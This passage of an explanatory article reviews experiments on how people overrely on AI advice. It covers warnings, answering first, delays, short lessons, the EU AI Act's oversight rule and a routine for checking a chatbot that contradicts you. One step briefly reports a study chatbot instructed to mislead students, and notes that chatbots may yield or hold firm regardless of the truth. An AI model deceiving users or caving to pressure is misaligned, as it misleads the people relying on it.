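The instruction made almost no difference to either number. In a more sensitive analysis, the sceptical group benefited slightly less from right advice, with no clear reduction in the harm from wrong advice. Some people would have changed their answers over several days anyway, but this should have affected both groups equally.

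People saw that instruction only once, before they started. Peters and Scharlau point to an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer stayed on the screen throughout and did reduce overreliance. A reminder at the moment of decision may be more useful than one read 20 minutes earlier. But people can learn to ignore a sentence that appears under every answer. Skitka's students who saw the word "Verify" with each instruction made just as many errors as those who didn't.

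### Answering first and slowing down

If the problem is that people never form a view of their own, one safeguard could be to have them form one before they see the AI's. Agudo and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having people judge the guilt of imaginary defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice lowered accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterwards.

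Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a similar approach in 2021 with 199 people. They compared ordinary AI suggestions, which came with explanations, with three "cognitive forcing" designs meant to make people think. Depending on the design, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. A company that picks its design by user satisfaction would probably reject the designs that best reduce overreliance.

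Answering first doesn't strongly protect people against an argument. The students in the bathtub study and the dermatologists in Chanda's study all answered alone first, and many still gave up correct answers. Committing to an answer may also make people hold on to a wrong one.

Delays may have a similar drawback, because extra time could easily make people more reluctant to accept any advice. In an experiment with Estonian school students (Puppart and Aru, 2025, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*), those who took longer to decide followed less of ChatGPT's wrong advice, with a correlation of −0.41, but also ignored more of its right advice, with a correlation of 0.35. Students who doubt ChatGPT may take longer to decide, so this doesn't show what would happen if a program made everyone wait.

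The evidence that making people reflect on their reasoning helps is weaker, partly because Ren's study reports contradictory figures. No one has properly tested a chatbot that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers, either. Paying people for accuracy helps somewhat, though Constantin notes that people paid this way in the film experiments were still much less accurate than those without AI.

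### Short lessons about AI

Puppart and Aru mainly tested whether a short lesson would help. Their 36 students, aged 18 or 19, read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it goes wrong and how to use it well. They then saw ChatGPT's real answers to eight maths puzzles, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

Students who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for the other students, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19%, and this difference was statistically significant. If both differences are real, the longer text would do more harm than good at almost any realistic level of chatbot accuracy. With a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, it would lower the share of answers that students judge correctly by about 13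 percentage points.

The experiment was very small, though, and it exaggerated the harm of rejecting advice. When a student turned down ChatGPT's answer, the program removed it from the options, so anyone who rejected a right answer was certain to get the puzzle wrong. Students rejected a wrong answer 69 times and then found the right one only 22 times, so many of them had no correct answer to keep.

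Other lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. In another experiment, 599 people saw a short animation, a set of images or neither, then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT health questions. The lessons made people less willing to ask about riskier matters but no less willing to ask about safer ones. A good lesson should produce this selective caution, but the experiment measured only what people said they would do.

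Practice in checking answers may matter more than information about AI. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop for middle-school pupils on using a language model for science problems. The 76 pupils who took part gave better answers than 40 who did not, and were better at judging whether the model was right. The paper argues that lessons should train pupils to question and check answers as well as teach them how AI works, but that two hours is unlikely to produce lasting expertise. The Pakistani doctors in Qazi's trial were still vulnerable to planted errors after a 20-hour course.

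### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias by name. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, and can disregard or reverse that output.

Amendments postponed Article 14 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about medicine or law. The article would cover a system built on a chatbot if its developer intended it for a listed use, such as ranking job applicants, but not a student asking a chatbot about ice in a bathtub.

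Even where the article applies, experiments suggest that what it requires is not enough. Vicente and Matute point out that current laws don't define adequate human oversight. In their third experiment, more than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed it making errors, and their average estimates of its error rate were close to the actual rate. They still followed it on about a third of the samples it got wrong. Explaining automation bias beforehand only partly helped Skitka's students. A developer who met the requirement with a training slide would probably prevent only a few mistakes.

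### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Effect | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | People follow less wrong advice | Some right advice lost; people like the system less | Moderate: one sizeable experiment, with hedges placed at random |
| Confidence labels | Small changes in opinion; no overall gain in decisions | May replace checking | Moderate that labels alone do little |
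| Showing the reasoning | More right advice accepted; no more wrong advice rejected | Makes people readier to agree | Moderate, from one kind of task |
| Accuracy figure with coloured signals | Higher scores for doctors | Needs signals that track real errors | Limited: one trial with 72 physicians |
| Declining to answer | Fewer wrong answers for people to follow | Fewer right answers | Strong for models, little for users |
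| Warning beforehand | From no effect to roughly half as many errors | Can slightly reduce the benefit of right advice | Mixed |
| Answering first | Less harm from wrong advice | Effort; people may cling to wrong answers | Moderate |
| Forced delay | Less overreliance | People dislike it; they may reject more right advice | Limited |
| Short text about AI | No consistent effect | Almost twice as much right advice rejected in one experiment | Weak and conflicting |
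| Practical workshop | Better answers and better judgment of the AI's | Two hours of teaching | Limited: one study of 116 pupils |

Source labels and notes for older users are missing from the table because Yu's experiment contained no wrong answers for them to catch.

### When a chatbot contradicts something you firmly believe

Nobody has tested the following routine as a whole, but each step has some support.

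1. Write down your answer and your reason for it before you read the chatbot's argument. Agudo's participants resisted wrong advice better when they had made their own judgment first.
2. Work out whether you have checked the answer or only feel sure of it. Many people in the bathtub study were almost certain of answers that were wrong. A simple fact that rules out the chatbot's answer is worth much more than a feeling.
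3. Don't try to settle the matter by arguing with the chatbot. In the bathtub study, a conversation persuaded far more students to drop a correct answer than a one-line message did. That chatbot had instructions to mislead them, but an ordinary one may also back down or stand firm for reasons unrelated to the truth.
4. Look for the answer somewhere else, and open the page instead of trusting the title of a link. In the hedging experiment, people without AI nearly always searched for themselves. They got 65% of the questions right where the AI was wrong, about twice the rate of people who saw its unhedged answers.
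5. If you can't check, ask which of you is more often right about this kind of question. The arithmetic of disagreement favours switching only if the chatbot is. When a mistake would be serious, it is better to suspend judgment and ask someone who knows the subject.
6. When you learn the truth, compare it with your first answer as well as your final one. Otherwise you may blame yourself for the chatbot's mistake, as the chess players seem to have done with their AI.
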